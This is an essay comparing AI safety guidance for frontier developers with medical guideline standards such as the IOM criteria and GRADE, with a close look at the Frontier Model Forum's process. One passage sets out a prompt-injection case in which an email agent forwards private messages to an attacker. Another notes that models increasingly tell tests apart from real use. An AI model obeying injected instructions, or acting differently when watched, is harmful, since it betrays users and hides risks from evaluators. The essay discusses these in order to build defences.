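# AI safety guidance written for frontier developers, and how it compares with clinical guidelines

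## What these documents are, and what medicine means by a guideline

AI safety guidance for frontier developers advises the companies that build the most capable AI models on how to test and guard those models and decide whether to release them. Industry bodies, governments, universities and expert meetings have published such advice since 2023, based partly on safety research and partly on what the companies already do. Medicine has an older and much stricter form of professional advice, the clinical practice guideline, and the rules for writing one provide a standard for judging the AI documents.

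The staff who test a new AI model, and the managers who decide whether to release it, cannot read every paper on AI safety. Somebody has to read the research for them, judge which findings are reliable and turn those into advice. Doctors faced the same problem decades ago. MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, gained 5,000 randomised trials a year between 1978 and 1985 and 25,000 a year between 1994 and 2001, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011). Critics also suspected that much of this literature was biased. The Institute, a US advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, wanted guidelines to be based on both a review of the research and an appraisal of its quality.

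### The vocabulary of frontier AI safety

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. A company can drop out of the group if its models stop improving while other companies' models keep improving.

Before a release, a developer's staff run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause severe harm. Evaluators might ask the model to troubleshoot a virology experiment and compare its answers with those of trained virologists. A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which the developer must do more testing, add safeguards or stop, such as the point where a model gives a biology student substantial help towards making a weapon. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk, such as a filter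 that blocks instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, combines these elements in a published company policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. In outside testing, or third-party assessment, people who do not work for the developer assess its model or safeguards, as when a government institute tests a model before release.

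A safety framework binds, at most, the company that wrote it. A guidance document is any text that condenses research or practice into advice for developers, so it has a wider audience. The shortest kind is the issue brief, which covers one practice or risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, has published one on early best practices for safety evaluations. The Forum's technical reports, including one on capability assessments, are longer and more detailed. A consensus statement reports what a named group of experts agrees on, as the Singapore Consensus does for research priorities. A profile or playbook adds specific actions to a general risk-management standard for one kind of technology or user. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote one for general-purpose AI. A code of practice sets out how companies can meet their legal duties, and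 the European Union has one for general-purpose AI.

These labels indicate a document's length, authorship and legal standing, but not how its writers chose their evidence, which medicine is strict about.

### The Institute of Medicine's definition and standards

The Institute first defined clinical practice guidelines about twenty years before the 2011 report, as "systematically developed statements" to help practitioners and patients decide on care in specific circumstances. Under that definition, a group of specialists who followed an orderly procedure could arguably have called their opinions a guideline. The 2011 committee defined guidelines more strictly, as "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care", and required them to be informed by a systematic review of the studies and a comparison of the possible benefits and harms of each treatment option.

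The committee meant this definition to separate guidelines from consensus statements and expert advice. A consensus statement on AI safety is therefore not a guideline in the medical sense, even if its signatories are eminent. This does not imply that the statement is poor, since the committee accepted that other forms of guidance may have value and left them outside its study.

Congress had ordered the study in 2008, and the committee found plenty to object to. An international database already listed more than 3,700 guidelines from 39 countries, yet the Institute of Medicine judged that the quality of guideline development had been unsatisfactory for decades. Panels did not disclose their methods, drew their members from too narrow a circle, or left conflicts of interest unmanaged. (A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could bias the people who write a recommendation.)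 The committee answered with eight standards:

1. The panel makes public how it developed the guideline and who paid for it.
2. Candidates disclose their interests before they join, members with conflicts form no more than a minority, the chair has none, and funders take no part in the work.
3. The panel combines experts in method, clinicians and people whom the advice will affect, including a current or former patient and a patient advocate.
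4. The panel works from systematic reviews that meet a companion set of standards.
5. For every recommendation the panel explains its reasoning, describes benefits, harms and gaps in the evidence, rates both its confidence in the evidence and the strength of the recommendation, and reports any disagreement.
6. Each recommendation specifies the action and the circumstances that call for it, in words that let others check compliance when the recommendation is strong.
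7. Outside reviewers from every interested group comment, the public sees a draft, and the panel records why it did or did not change the text.
8. The guideline carries the dates of its publication, its evidence review and its next planned review, and the panel follows the literature and revises when important new evidence appears.

The committee considered fields with hardly any good studies, using rare cancers as its example. The panel must still search for evidence, then describe and rate whatever it finds. A systematic review that finds no high-quality study still satisfies the fourth standard. Anyone who argues that frontier AI is too new for this method needs to address this reasoning.

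The standards also have weaknesses. The committee based them on the literature, expert consensus and public comment, so their foundations are somewhat closer to those of a consensus statement than to those of the guidelines they govern. The committee expected later researchers to test their reliability and validity. In *Needs assessment for updating IOM standards for trustworthy clinical practice guidelines*, Wolfkiel, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) credit the standards with significant influence on healthcare but argue that medicine has changed so fast that they need reassessing. The standards remain in use. The US National Guideline Clearinghouse turned them into NEATS, a 15-item scoring instrument, which *Modifications to the NEATS instrument for more appropriate and reproducible assessment* compares with the widely accepted AGREE II tool.

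### How a systematic review differs from an expert's reading list

An expert asked for the evidence on a question will name the papers she knows. Even if she is honest, those are likely to be the famous ones, the ones her colleagues wrote and the ones that agree with her, and her reader cannot see what she left out. Cochrane, the organisation that pioneered the systematic review in health care, identifies this bias as the main problem with ad hoc searching and selection.

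In a systematic review, the reviewers first frame a question in four parts: the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome (PICO). They then decide which studies will count, before they know what those studies found. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues add, in *Chapter I* of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, that the team documents its methods in advance in a protocol. Only then do the reviewers search, apply the criteria to everything they find, appraise each study and, where the results allow it, combine them statistically in a meta-analysis.

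The same frame would fit a developer's question about AI, such as whether removing virology papers from the training data makes a model less useful to a would-be attacker. The population is models of a certain capability, the intervention is the removal, the comparison is the same model with the papers left in, and the outcome is how far people get with the model's help. If reviewers define all four in advance, they cannot later switch to an easier outcome, such as the model's score on a multiple-choice test, without anyone noticing.

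### How GRADE rates evidence and recommendations

After reviewers collect the studies, a panel judges how far to trust them. Most guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to do this. An informal group of researchers began developing it in 2000. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* reports that more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries endorse or use it.

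GRADE keeps two judgements apart. Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be in an estimated effect; strength of recommendation is how firmly the panel advises an action once it has also considered harms, costs and what people want. The GRADE Working Group defines certainty more exactly, as the certainty that the true effect "lies on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range". (A threshold here is a size of effect that matters to the decision, and has nothing to do with thresholds in AI safety frameworks.)

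BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* describes four levels of certainty in evidence. High certainty means that the raters are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and moderate certainty means that they think it is probably close. At low certainty the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and at very low certainty it probably is. Raters assign a level to each outcome separately, because a body of studies may give good evidence on deaths but poor evidence on quality of life. The overall rating is usually the lowest among the outcomes that are critical to the decision.

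Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high. Observational studies start at low because people who received a treatment may differ from those who did not in ways that statistical adjustment fails to remove. Raters then move the rating up or down for the following reasons.

| Reason | Direction | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Flaws in the design or conduct of the studies could have distorted the result |
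| Imprecision | Down | The right decision would differ between the two ends of the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data |
| Inconsistency | Down | Studies of the same question reach clearly different results |
| Indirectness | Down | The studies concern other people, settings or outcomes than the recommendation does |
| Publication bias | Down | Some studies, typically those with unwelcome results, probably never appeared |
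| Large effect | Up | The effect is too big for hidden differences between the groups to explain easily |
| Dose-response gradient | Up | More of the treatment brings more of the effect |
| Opposing bias | Up | The remaining differences between the groups would have shrunk the effect |

In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) advise raters to treat evidence from studies without a comparison group as very low certainty, the lowest rating, in almost every case. They make one exception, for harms that only treated people can suffer. Their example is a study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy, which found 1.64 cases of intestinal bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000 within 30 days. Such injuries hardly ever occur spontaneously in any given month, so the researchers could tell what would have happened without the procedure and needed no control group.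 The study therefore counts as high-certainty evidence.

Applying GRADE requires judgement, and BMJ Best Practice concedes that two competent people can rate the same studies differently. Guyatt and colleagues cite published reviews in which one team classed a study as having a high risk of bias after a single serious flaw, another after two and a third only after three. They doubt that anyone will ever establish how often a risk of bias produces actual bias. GRADE makes a panel's judgement visible, so a critic can find the step she disagrees with and work out how the rating would change.

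After assessing the evidence, the panel makes a strong or conditional recommendation for or against an action. A strong recommendation means that all or almost all informed people would choose the action. A conditional recommendation, which many authors call weak, means that informed people would differ, so doctor and patient need to talk it through. A panel is more likely to make a conditional recommendation when the evidence is of low certainty, benefits and harms are closely balanced, people's values vary widely, or the cost is high. A recommendation can therefore be conditional even when the evidence is excellent. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) says that panels should generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, and should make conditional ones when certainty is low, except in special circumstances.

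### An example: steroids for covid-19

In June 2020 the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British trial, reported that dexamethasone reduced deaths among hospital patients with covid-19. Dexamethasone is a corticosteroid, a type of cheap drug that reduces inflammation. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Lamontagne, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2020) describes how a World Health Organization panel used that result and others to develop its advice.

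The panel considered whether patients with covid-19 should receive corticosteroids on top of usual care, with death within about 28 days as the critical outcome. It had 23 members, including two patients who had survived the disease, and the organisers found no relevant conflict of interest among the 23. Before any discussion, the members agreed that a simple majority would decide the direction of a recommendation and that a strong recommendation would need 80% support.

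The panel had eight randomised trials with 7,184 patients, and seven of the trials reported deaths by severity of illness. Among critically ill patients, the drugs lowered the risk of death by a fifth, or 87 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients (confidence interval 124 fewer to 41 fewer). Among patients with severe but not critical disease, there were 67 fewer deaths per 1,000 (100 fewer to 27 fewer). Both intervals include only reductions in deaths, and the panel rated both results as moderate certainty.

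For patients with milder disease, by contrast, the estimate was an increase of 39 deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 12 fewer to 107 more. The panel lowered its rating of this evidence twice, from high to low. The first reduction was for imprecision, because the interval included both a benefit that would lead a doctor to give the drug and a harm that would lead a doctor to withhold it. The second was for risk of bias, because the trial lacked blinding (concealing who receives the drug).

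The members also weighed side effects, chiefly raised blood sugar in 46 more patients per 1,000, and the drugs' low price and wide availability. They strongly recommended corticosteroids in severe and critical disease. In milder disease they issued a conditional recommendation against them, because they thought most patients would decline the drug but some might want it after talking to a doctor. Only the strong recommendation had to be put to a vote, after the panel failed to reach consensus, so "strong" does not mean that everybody agreed.

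The panel also acknowledged that one of its thresholds was arbitrary. It defined severe disease partly by an oxygen saturation below 90% and told clinicians to treat doubtful cases as severe. Writers who set capability thresholds for AI models face much the same problem and could make the same admission.

The panel reviewed the evidence on 17 July and the guideline appeared on 4 September, less than three months after the RECOVERY report. Version 1 included a note on a further trial that the panel had considered in the meantime, which had not changed its advice. A careful method therefore need not be slow, although this panel was lucky to have large trials on exactly its question and a partner organisation that already kept a running review of the evidence.

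### Questions to put to any guidance document

*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) gives clinicians six questions to ask about a guideline: Are the recommendations clear? Did the panel consider all the alternatives? Did it consider all the outcomes that matter to patients? Is the advice based on an up-to-date systematic review? Does the strength of the advice match the certainty of the evidence? Did anyone manage the conflicts of interest? These questions are designed for documents intended as clinical guidelines. Guidance on AI is more varied, so simpler questions suit it better.

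- Who wrote it? The people who know most about frontier practice often work for frontier developers, just as the surgeons who know an operation best earn money from it. The Institute of Medicine accepts that a panel may need such people, and limits them to a minority.
- For whom did they write it? A usable recommendation names the person who should act, the action and the occasion. "Developers should test thoroughly" names none of these precisely enough for anyone to check.
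- From what evidence? The reader should be able to find out whether the authors searched for studies by stated rules or cited what they knew, and how certain they consider each claim.
- Which harms did they weigh? Advice has costs too. A filter against weapons questions may also turn away legitimate biologists, and a long test may hold back a useful product.
- Who reviewed it? Comments from colleagues who share the authors' views count for less than comments from outsiders, particularly if the authors published their replies.
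- When will they revise it? A date of publication is the minimum. Better is a date for the next review, or a list of events that would bring it forward.
- Who follows it? Here the medical standards give the least help. They require wording that allows a check on compliance, but no standard obliges a panel to find out whether doctors complied or whether patients did better, even though the committee itself considered it important to evaluate guidelines for their effect on health.

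## Choosing the reader and wording advice that the reader can act on

The writer of a guidance document must first decide who will read it and what that reader should be able to do afterwards. The existing documents are awkward models for this because they cover the same subjects in the same vocabulary but were written for three different purposes: to describe what companies do, to recommend what companies should do, and to set out what researchers should study.

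### Three jobs that look alike

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is a clear example of description. It compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies and was published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

The Berkeley profiles consist of recommendations. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) covers general-purpose AI. In February 2026, Madkour, Newman and colleagues added a profile for AI agents, systems that use outside tools to carry out tasks for a user. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, lists the intended readers of this second profile as developers, deployers (organisations that put an agent into service), policymakers, evaluators and regulators.

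In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) discuss research priorities and call the work "not a policy document". However, the same volume includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents, with practical guidance for the companies that build and run them. Anyone who cites "the Singapore Consensus" for a recommendation therefore needs to specify which part they mean.

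A shorter text can also mix description, recommendations and open research questions, and often the verb is the only clue to which one a sentence contains. The Frontier Model Forum's eleven-page *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes how some developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions. It also recommends a principle, that "robust agent security should not rely on detection alone". Its open research questions then include a scheme for granting permissions task by task that "may be a promising approach".

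Guidance can also shift easily from describing practices to recommending them. In *Foundational Security Practices*, the Frontier Model Forum said it would "document emerging practices" in security. In its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), a letter to a US government centre for AI standards, it said it uses its member firms' expertise to "develop industry best practices". The two phrases sound alike, but calling a practice "best" is a judgement that somebody has to defend.

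Governments back two more documents, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The table also lists the European Union's code of practice, the only entry directly tied to legal duties.

| Document | Reader | Job | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, *Emerging processes* | Leading AI organisations, and people who want to understand their policies | Lists practices, some in use and some only under discussion | None; "for information only" |
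| METR, *Common Elements* | No particular reader named | Describes company frameworks | None |
| Bengio and colleagues, International AI Safety Report | Policymakers | Describes research and practice | None |
| Barrett and colleagues, general-purpose AI profile | Organisations that manage the risks of these models | Recommends | None |
| Madkour and colleagues, agentic profile | Developers, deployers, policymakers, evaluators, regulators | Recommends | None |
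| Frontier Model Forum, agent security brief | Developers, deployers and users of agents | Describes, recommends and lists research questions | None |
| Casper and Mindermann, main report | Research funders and policymakers | Sets research priorities | None |
| Casper and Mindermann, companion report | Agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms | Describes and recommends | None; findings "exploratory" |
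| European Union, code of practice | Companies that sign it | Sets out how to meet legal duties | Signatories undertake to follow it |

### Three choices of reader

The British government published *Emerging processes* on 27 October 2023, five days before it opened an international AI Safety Summit. Six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) released their own safety policies the same day at the government's request. The government intended the document for companies drafting a safety policy and for outsiders reading one.

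The UK government's "Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety" gave companies a "potential menu" of nine processes. Many leading companies had already committed to six of them in July 2023, including model evaluations and security controls. The government added monitoring of misuse, controls on training data, and responsible capability scaling, in which a company decides in advance what safeguards each level of risk will trigger. It did not suggest or require any particular combination, and it warned that some of the measures might prove infeasible or undesirable.

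A menu of practices lets a company choose, but it doesn't show outsiders how many the company should have chosen. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues nevertheless used the menu as a marking scheme in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. Fifteen researchers gave each of the six companies zero, one or two points on each of 42 practices. Anthropic scored highest, with 82%, and Meta lowest, with 48%. The reviewers treated all 42 as practices that the companies "should be following", which the government had been careful not to claim. But officials had encouraged this misreading by describing the same processes as "inspiration and best practices" in the UK government's press notice, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The scores made it possible to compare companies, but a company lost the same points whether it had a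 good reason to omit a practice or had never considered it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* has a narrower aim. The first edition (2024) compared three company frameworks. The edition published on 9 December 2025 compares twelve and records which of nine elements each contains. All twelve include deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could copy and run. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only seven include an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests.

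A company can use these counts to see where it differs from its competitors, but not to tell who is right. Writing an update procedure takes little work, while drawing out everything a model can do takes a lot of staff time, so the most common elements may just be the easiest ones. METR also counts a firm promise and a loose one equally. OpenAI writes, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. xAI writes of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR credits both companies with capability thresholds, but it prints the two passages, so a careful reader can see the difference.

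METR proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, which gives it some stake in their success. Its comparison also goes out of date quickly. The December edition covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its summary still refers in one sentence to "all three policies", apparently left over from 2024. Anyone who relies on an entry should check the company's current text.

Bengio and colleagues write for policymakers, at the request of the governments that attended the 2023 summit. More than 100 experts contributed, nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed a draft. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The report gives governments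 evidence for that decision but "does not make specific policy recommendations".

The International AI Safety Report summarizes evidence but stops before what GRADE, a framework used for clinical guidelines, calls the recommendation. Leaving out recommendations probably made the report possible, since nominees from China, India and the European Union could comment on one text without endorsing anybody's policy. It also makes the report less useful inside a company. A developer's testing staff can learn from it that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed before release, but they won't find instructions for changing their tests.

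Readers may find advice in the report anyway. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, writes in a foreword that it "highlights practical approaches", and he lists model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the "if-then" commitments in safety frameworks. Authors who describe some measures at length and others briefly already steer the reader a little, even if they recommend nothing.

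### A test of usable advice

An author who does mean to recommend something needs wording that a reader can act on. The Institute of Medicine's standard on wording can usually take the actor for granted, because the clinician treating the patient is the one reading. Advice on AI has no such obvious addressee. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for an agent's security among developers, deployers, providers of tools, the owners of websites and services that agents visit, and users. Usable advice on AI therefore has to answer four questions:

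- Who acts?
- What event or condition triggers the action?
- What exactly does that person or company do?
- How can someone else tell that they did it?

A clinician can act on the World Health Organization's advice on steroids for covid-19, which is to give a corticosteroid when a patient's oxygen saturation is below 90%. The patient's chart shows whether the clinician did so.

The UK government set a similar standard for triggers, asking companies to define each threshold by observations so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model had crossed it. Officials conceded that the science of evaluation was too young to provide such observations for every risk, and suggested supplementing them with expert forecasts and exploratory tests. Guidance writers may therefore have to use an imperfect trigger, but they can still state what it is.

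### One piece of advice in three documents

Three documents from 2026 advise giving an AI agent only the access it needs, which security engineers call least privilege. The Frontier Model Forum illustrates the danger of broader access with an email agent. An attacker sends the agent a message containing hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The agent can't tell these instructions from its user's orders, so it collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. This theft succeeds only if the agent can read messages from strangers, see private data and send something out, a combination some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". An operator can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three abilities.

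The table compares the wording. Its Berkeley column follows the account in PPC Land.

| | Berkeley agentic profile (February) | Frontier Model Forum brief (3 June) | Casper and Mindermann, companion report (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | Apply "the cybersecurity principle of least privilege" | Limit actions and resources "to what is strictly necessary" | "the minimum necessary for its current task and context" |
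| Who acts? | Organisations in general | Deployers weigh the trade-offs; nobody in particular sets the limit | Agent developers, deployers and cloud platforms, each with their own duties |
| Trigger | Granting access to sensitive data or tools | No general trigger; a stricter rule for "higher risk" uses | A new task, or an action outside the task's scope |
| Action | Left to the reader | Several examples, such as email only to approved recipients | Limit permissions to the task, check tool access beforehand, isolate the agent |
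| Check | None attached; activity logs elsewhere | None attached; audit logs "where appropriate" elsewhere | None attached; action logs under a separate principle |

The Berkeley wording gives the least detail. A security engineer will know what "least privilege" means, but a manager could reasonably ask how little access that is and when it should end. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) raises a deeper objection. It argues that Madkour and colleagues recommend permissions fixed in advance, even though they recognise that an agent's scope grows and shrinks as it works. It proposes that software check each intended action against an approved list before the agent carries it out.

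He is promoting his own catalogue of 48 controls, so his verdict needs a second source. Casper and Mindermann provide one for his general point, reporting that Google also holds that an agent's permissions must follow its current task and that minimising them once is not enough. But he may be too harsh on the profile. PPC Land reports that Madkour and colleagues do recommend restricting an agent's capabilities and access in response to certain triggers, and shutting it down automatically if it reaches data outside its authorised scope.

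The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to a checkable rule in its discussion of the lethal trifecta, where it mentions a proposal that no agent should have all three abilities at once. An inspector could verify that from the agent's settings. But the Forum presents this as "one proposed mitigation", useful for "use cases deemed higher risk", and doesn't say who decides which use cases those are. Its actual instruction is that "deployers should weigh tradeoffs between agent usability and security controls appropriately". A deployer could claim to have complied after a minute's thought, without changing anything. Elsewhere in the same brief, the Forum asks for security guidance structured around each actor and what that actor controls, a standard this instruction doesn't meet.

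Casper and Mindermann assign duties to specific readers. Agent developers should limit permissions to the current task and build checks that run before the agent uses a tool. Deployers should decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms should supply closed environments with restricted access to files and networks. Where duties overlap, whoever controls the product should enforce the isolation. However, the first principle doesn't require anyone to keep records or run tests that would show compliance. It also requires deployers to prevent "excessive" access to the host machine but gives no way to measure what is excessive.

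The Singapore document also includes permissions that change with the task in its definition, whereas the Forum had treated them as a matter for research a month earlier. The Forum hesitated because many people want agents for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, and an agent that loses its access after each run becomes a nuisance. The two groups are connected through Chris Meserole of the Forum, who sat on the Singapore steering committee. A guidance writer who finds two respectable documents disagreeing like this should tell readers that the point is unsettled.

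Stanford University IT's *Responsible Agentic AI* is a better model for concrete wording. It tells people who use agents to "Choose read-only access unless write access is truly necessary". The guidance could be that plain because it was written for one kind of reader.

A version for frontier developers can be as plain if it covers only the agents that a company runs on its own systems:

> Before a team gives an AI agent a task on the company's systems, the team leader lists the files, tools and outside addresses that the task requires. The permission system gives the agent access to those items only, and makes it read-only unless the task requires changes. If the agent needs anything more, the team leader approves or refuses the request before the agent continues. The system withdraws all access when the task ends or, for a recurring task, after 30 days unless the team leader renews it.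 The system logs every grant, request, refusal and withdrawal. Each month a member of the security staff picks 20 tasks at random and compares the lists, the logs and the permissions still in force. Access that nobody listed or approved, or that outlasted its task or renewal date, counts as a failure. The security staff also report any listed item that the agent never used.

The team leader acts whenever there is a new task or a new request, and the monthly comparison adds a check that all three documents leave out. The 30-day limit addresses the Forum's concern about recurring jobs. Unused items are reported because a team leader could otherwise pass the check by listing the entire file system for every task. The figures of 30 days and 20 tasks are arbitrary, as the oxygen cut-off for covid-19 was, and a company with thousands of agents would need a larger sample.

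Agents used by customers need a separate version of the advice, because the customer would have to approve their requests. Team leaders may also come to approve requests out of habit. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through requests without reading them create an "illusion of oversight". A log in which no team leader ever refused a request would be a reason to check whether they were reading them. Precise wording makes it possible to test whether the advice works, but does not show that it does.

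### Why authors write vaguely, and what it costs

Authors have good reasons to avoid this much detail. One is that the systems differ. Casper and Mindermann report that OpenAI switches off network access by default for its Codex coding agents and lets them edit files only in the active workspace. The same settings would make a web-browsing agent useless. Microsoft similarly argues, in a passage that METR reproduces, that capability thresholds defined in words instead of numbers "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts".

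Precise words also create legal exposure. Under California's Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts, a large frontier developer "shall" write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A promise of monthly audits in that framework is probably easier for the state to enforce than a promise of "appropriate safeguards", which Amazon makes. Company lawyers who review a draft of shared guidance will probably prefer the vaguer wording, particularly if the company may later have to copy it into its own framework.

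AI also changes quickly, so an instruction that refers to a particular tool or test score may be out of date within months. Authors protect themselves by promising little. Eight of the eighteen issue briefs in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles.

Vague wording in the British menu caused problems as soon as people tried to use it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that all six companies satisfied the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", so it could not be used to tell which companies were careful. They suspected that its wording was too broad or vague. They also thought that Anthropic had misread the section on data controls as covering only users' data, when the government meant training data in general. Most of the points Anthropic lost were in that section, and the reviewers could not tell from its answer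 whether it lacked the practices or had only failed to report them.

Vague wording also hampers research. A systematic review starts from a defined intervention and comparison. Researchers could compare agents that lose their access after every task with agents that keep it, and count how many simulated attacks succeed against each. They could not test advice to weigh trade-offs "appropriately", because any decision a deployer made would count as following it.

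Authors can address most of the reasons for vagueness and still give specific advice. If systems differ, an author can write separate instructions for coding agents and browsing agents. If the technology changes fast, the author can give each instruction a review date. Doubt about the evidence doesn't justify vague wording either, since even the covid-19 panel's conditional advice on milder disease specified the drug and the patients. An author who is unsure whether it is worth withdrawing an agent's access after every task can likewise state that action exactly, recommend it conditionally and explain the doubt.

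## Drafting from what companies already do: the Frontier Model Forum

Writing exact instructions requires knowing how developers work, and much of that knowledge stays inside the companies. The Frontier Model Forum has access to it because the developers are its members. Its staff interview the people who test and safeguard the models, look for practices that the firms share, and publish them. This gives readers information that an outsider would have trouble collecting, but the Forum belongs to the companies it advises.

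### Who runs the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations. Member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives form the board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. He previously ran an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, have safety reviews that could delay a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years.

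The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives its operating revenue as $2 million in FY 2024 and $3 million in FY 2025. The report also lists the six board members, one from each company. Four have "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles, and none has a title in safety research.

The Institute of Medicine's limits on funders and members with conflicts of interest would rule out a guideline panel made up like the Forum's board. The comparison is not exact, because the board oversees an organisation and may play no part in drafting. The founders did plan to include outsiders, promising an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement of July 2023. They repeated the promise that October in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety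 Fund*. Neither the annual report nor the Forum's description of its own governance mentions an advisory board.

The Forum says it does not lobby, but it sends comments to US agencies, including the standards institute NIST, and it testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026. In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, says that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. The Forum presumably uses a narrower definition. Its audience still includes officials who may one day regulate its members.

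### From interviews to publication

The Forum describes its method a sentence or two at a time, in its papers and in reports on its work. Each paper belongs to a line of work, such as AI and biology, AI and cyber attacks, the security of AI models, or safety frameworks. The staff collect material in different ways.

- For the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024, they interviewed safety experts from the member firms and held workshops with them. They promised to include comments from outside researchers "where possible".
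- For three briefs on biology, they convened a working group of biosafety experts from inside and outside the firms. One of the three was the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).
- For the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published in November 2024, they combined the members' published frameworks with expert input and with the commitments that companies had made at a summit in Seoul that May. They called the result "a preliminary consensus among member firms".

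Somebody then writes a draft. On its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page, the Frontier Model Forum promises "careful review" before publication. Outsiders can comment afterwards, and some papers give an email address for this.

The evaluation brief, the components brief, a June 2025 report on thresholds and a July 2026 brief on biological tools have no named authors. On the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page, the Forum itself is listed as the author. The four papers also don't report how many people took part, what counted as agreement, whether anyone objected or who approved the final text. The annual report doesn't provide any of this information either. The covid-19 panel, by comparison, reported its size and voting rules. Without such details, it is hard to judge how far to trust the papers, because "preliminary consensus among member firms" could mean that six companies approved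 every line or that nobody objected at a workshop.

Readers also can't tell how the staff chose their literature. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, has 21 footnotes, most of them to outside work, including a RAND study published only eleven days earlier. But the Forum doesn't describe a search or rate the studies it cites. It writes that "recent evaluations" show agents choosing and operating biological tools, but the footnote cites a single study, described in its title as an initial assessment. The brief's main distinction, between helping novices and making experts more dangerous, came from conversations with experts.

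The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) offers "a snapshot of current practices" and describes the field as a whole instead of any one organisation's methods. Pooling their practices this way lets companies speak more freely, but the reader may be unable to tell whether a technique is routine at all six firms or being tried at one.

### The output so far

By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports.

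| Year | Issue briefs | Technical reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 0 |
| 2025 | 4 | 4 |
| 2026, to September | 6 | 1 |

The Frontier Model Forum's first brief, from October 2023, defined red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Several briefs in 2024 covered general questions, such as what a safety framework should contain. Later papers cover narrower subjects, such as agent security and third-party assessments. The most recent technical report is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

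The Forum has since released a scoring system for jailbreaks, which it presents in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors give each one from zero to three points on four scales: how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. They combine the points into a rating from low to critical so that companies can repair the most dangerous weaknesses first.

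This release improves on the earlier briefs in that the Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them "in consultation with our members". Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the system in the meantime.

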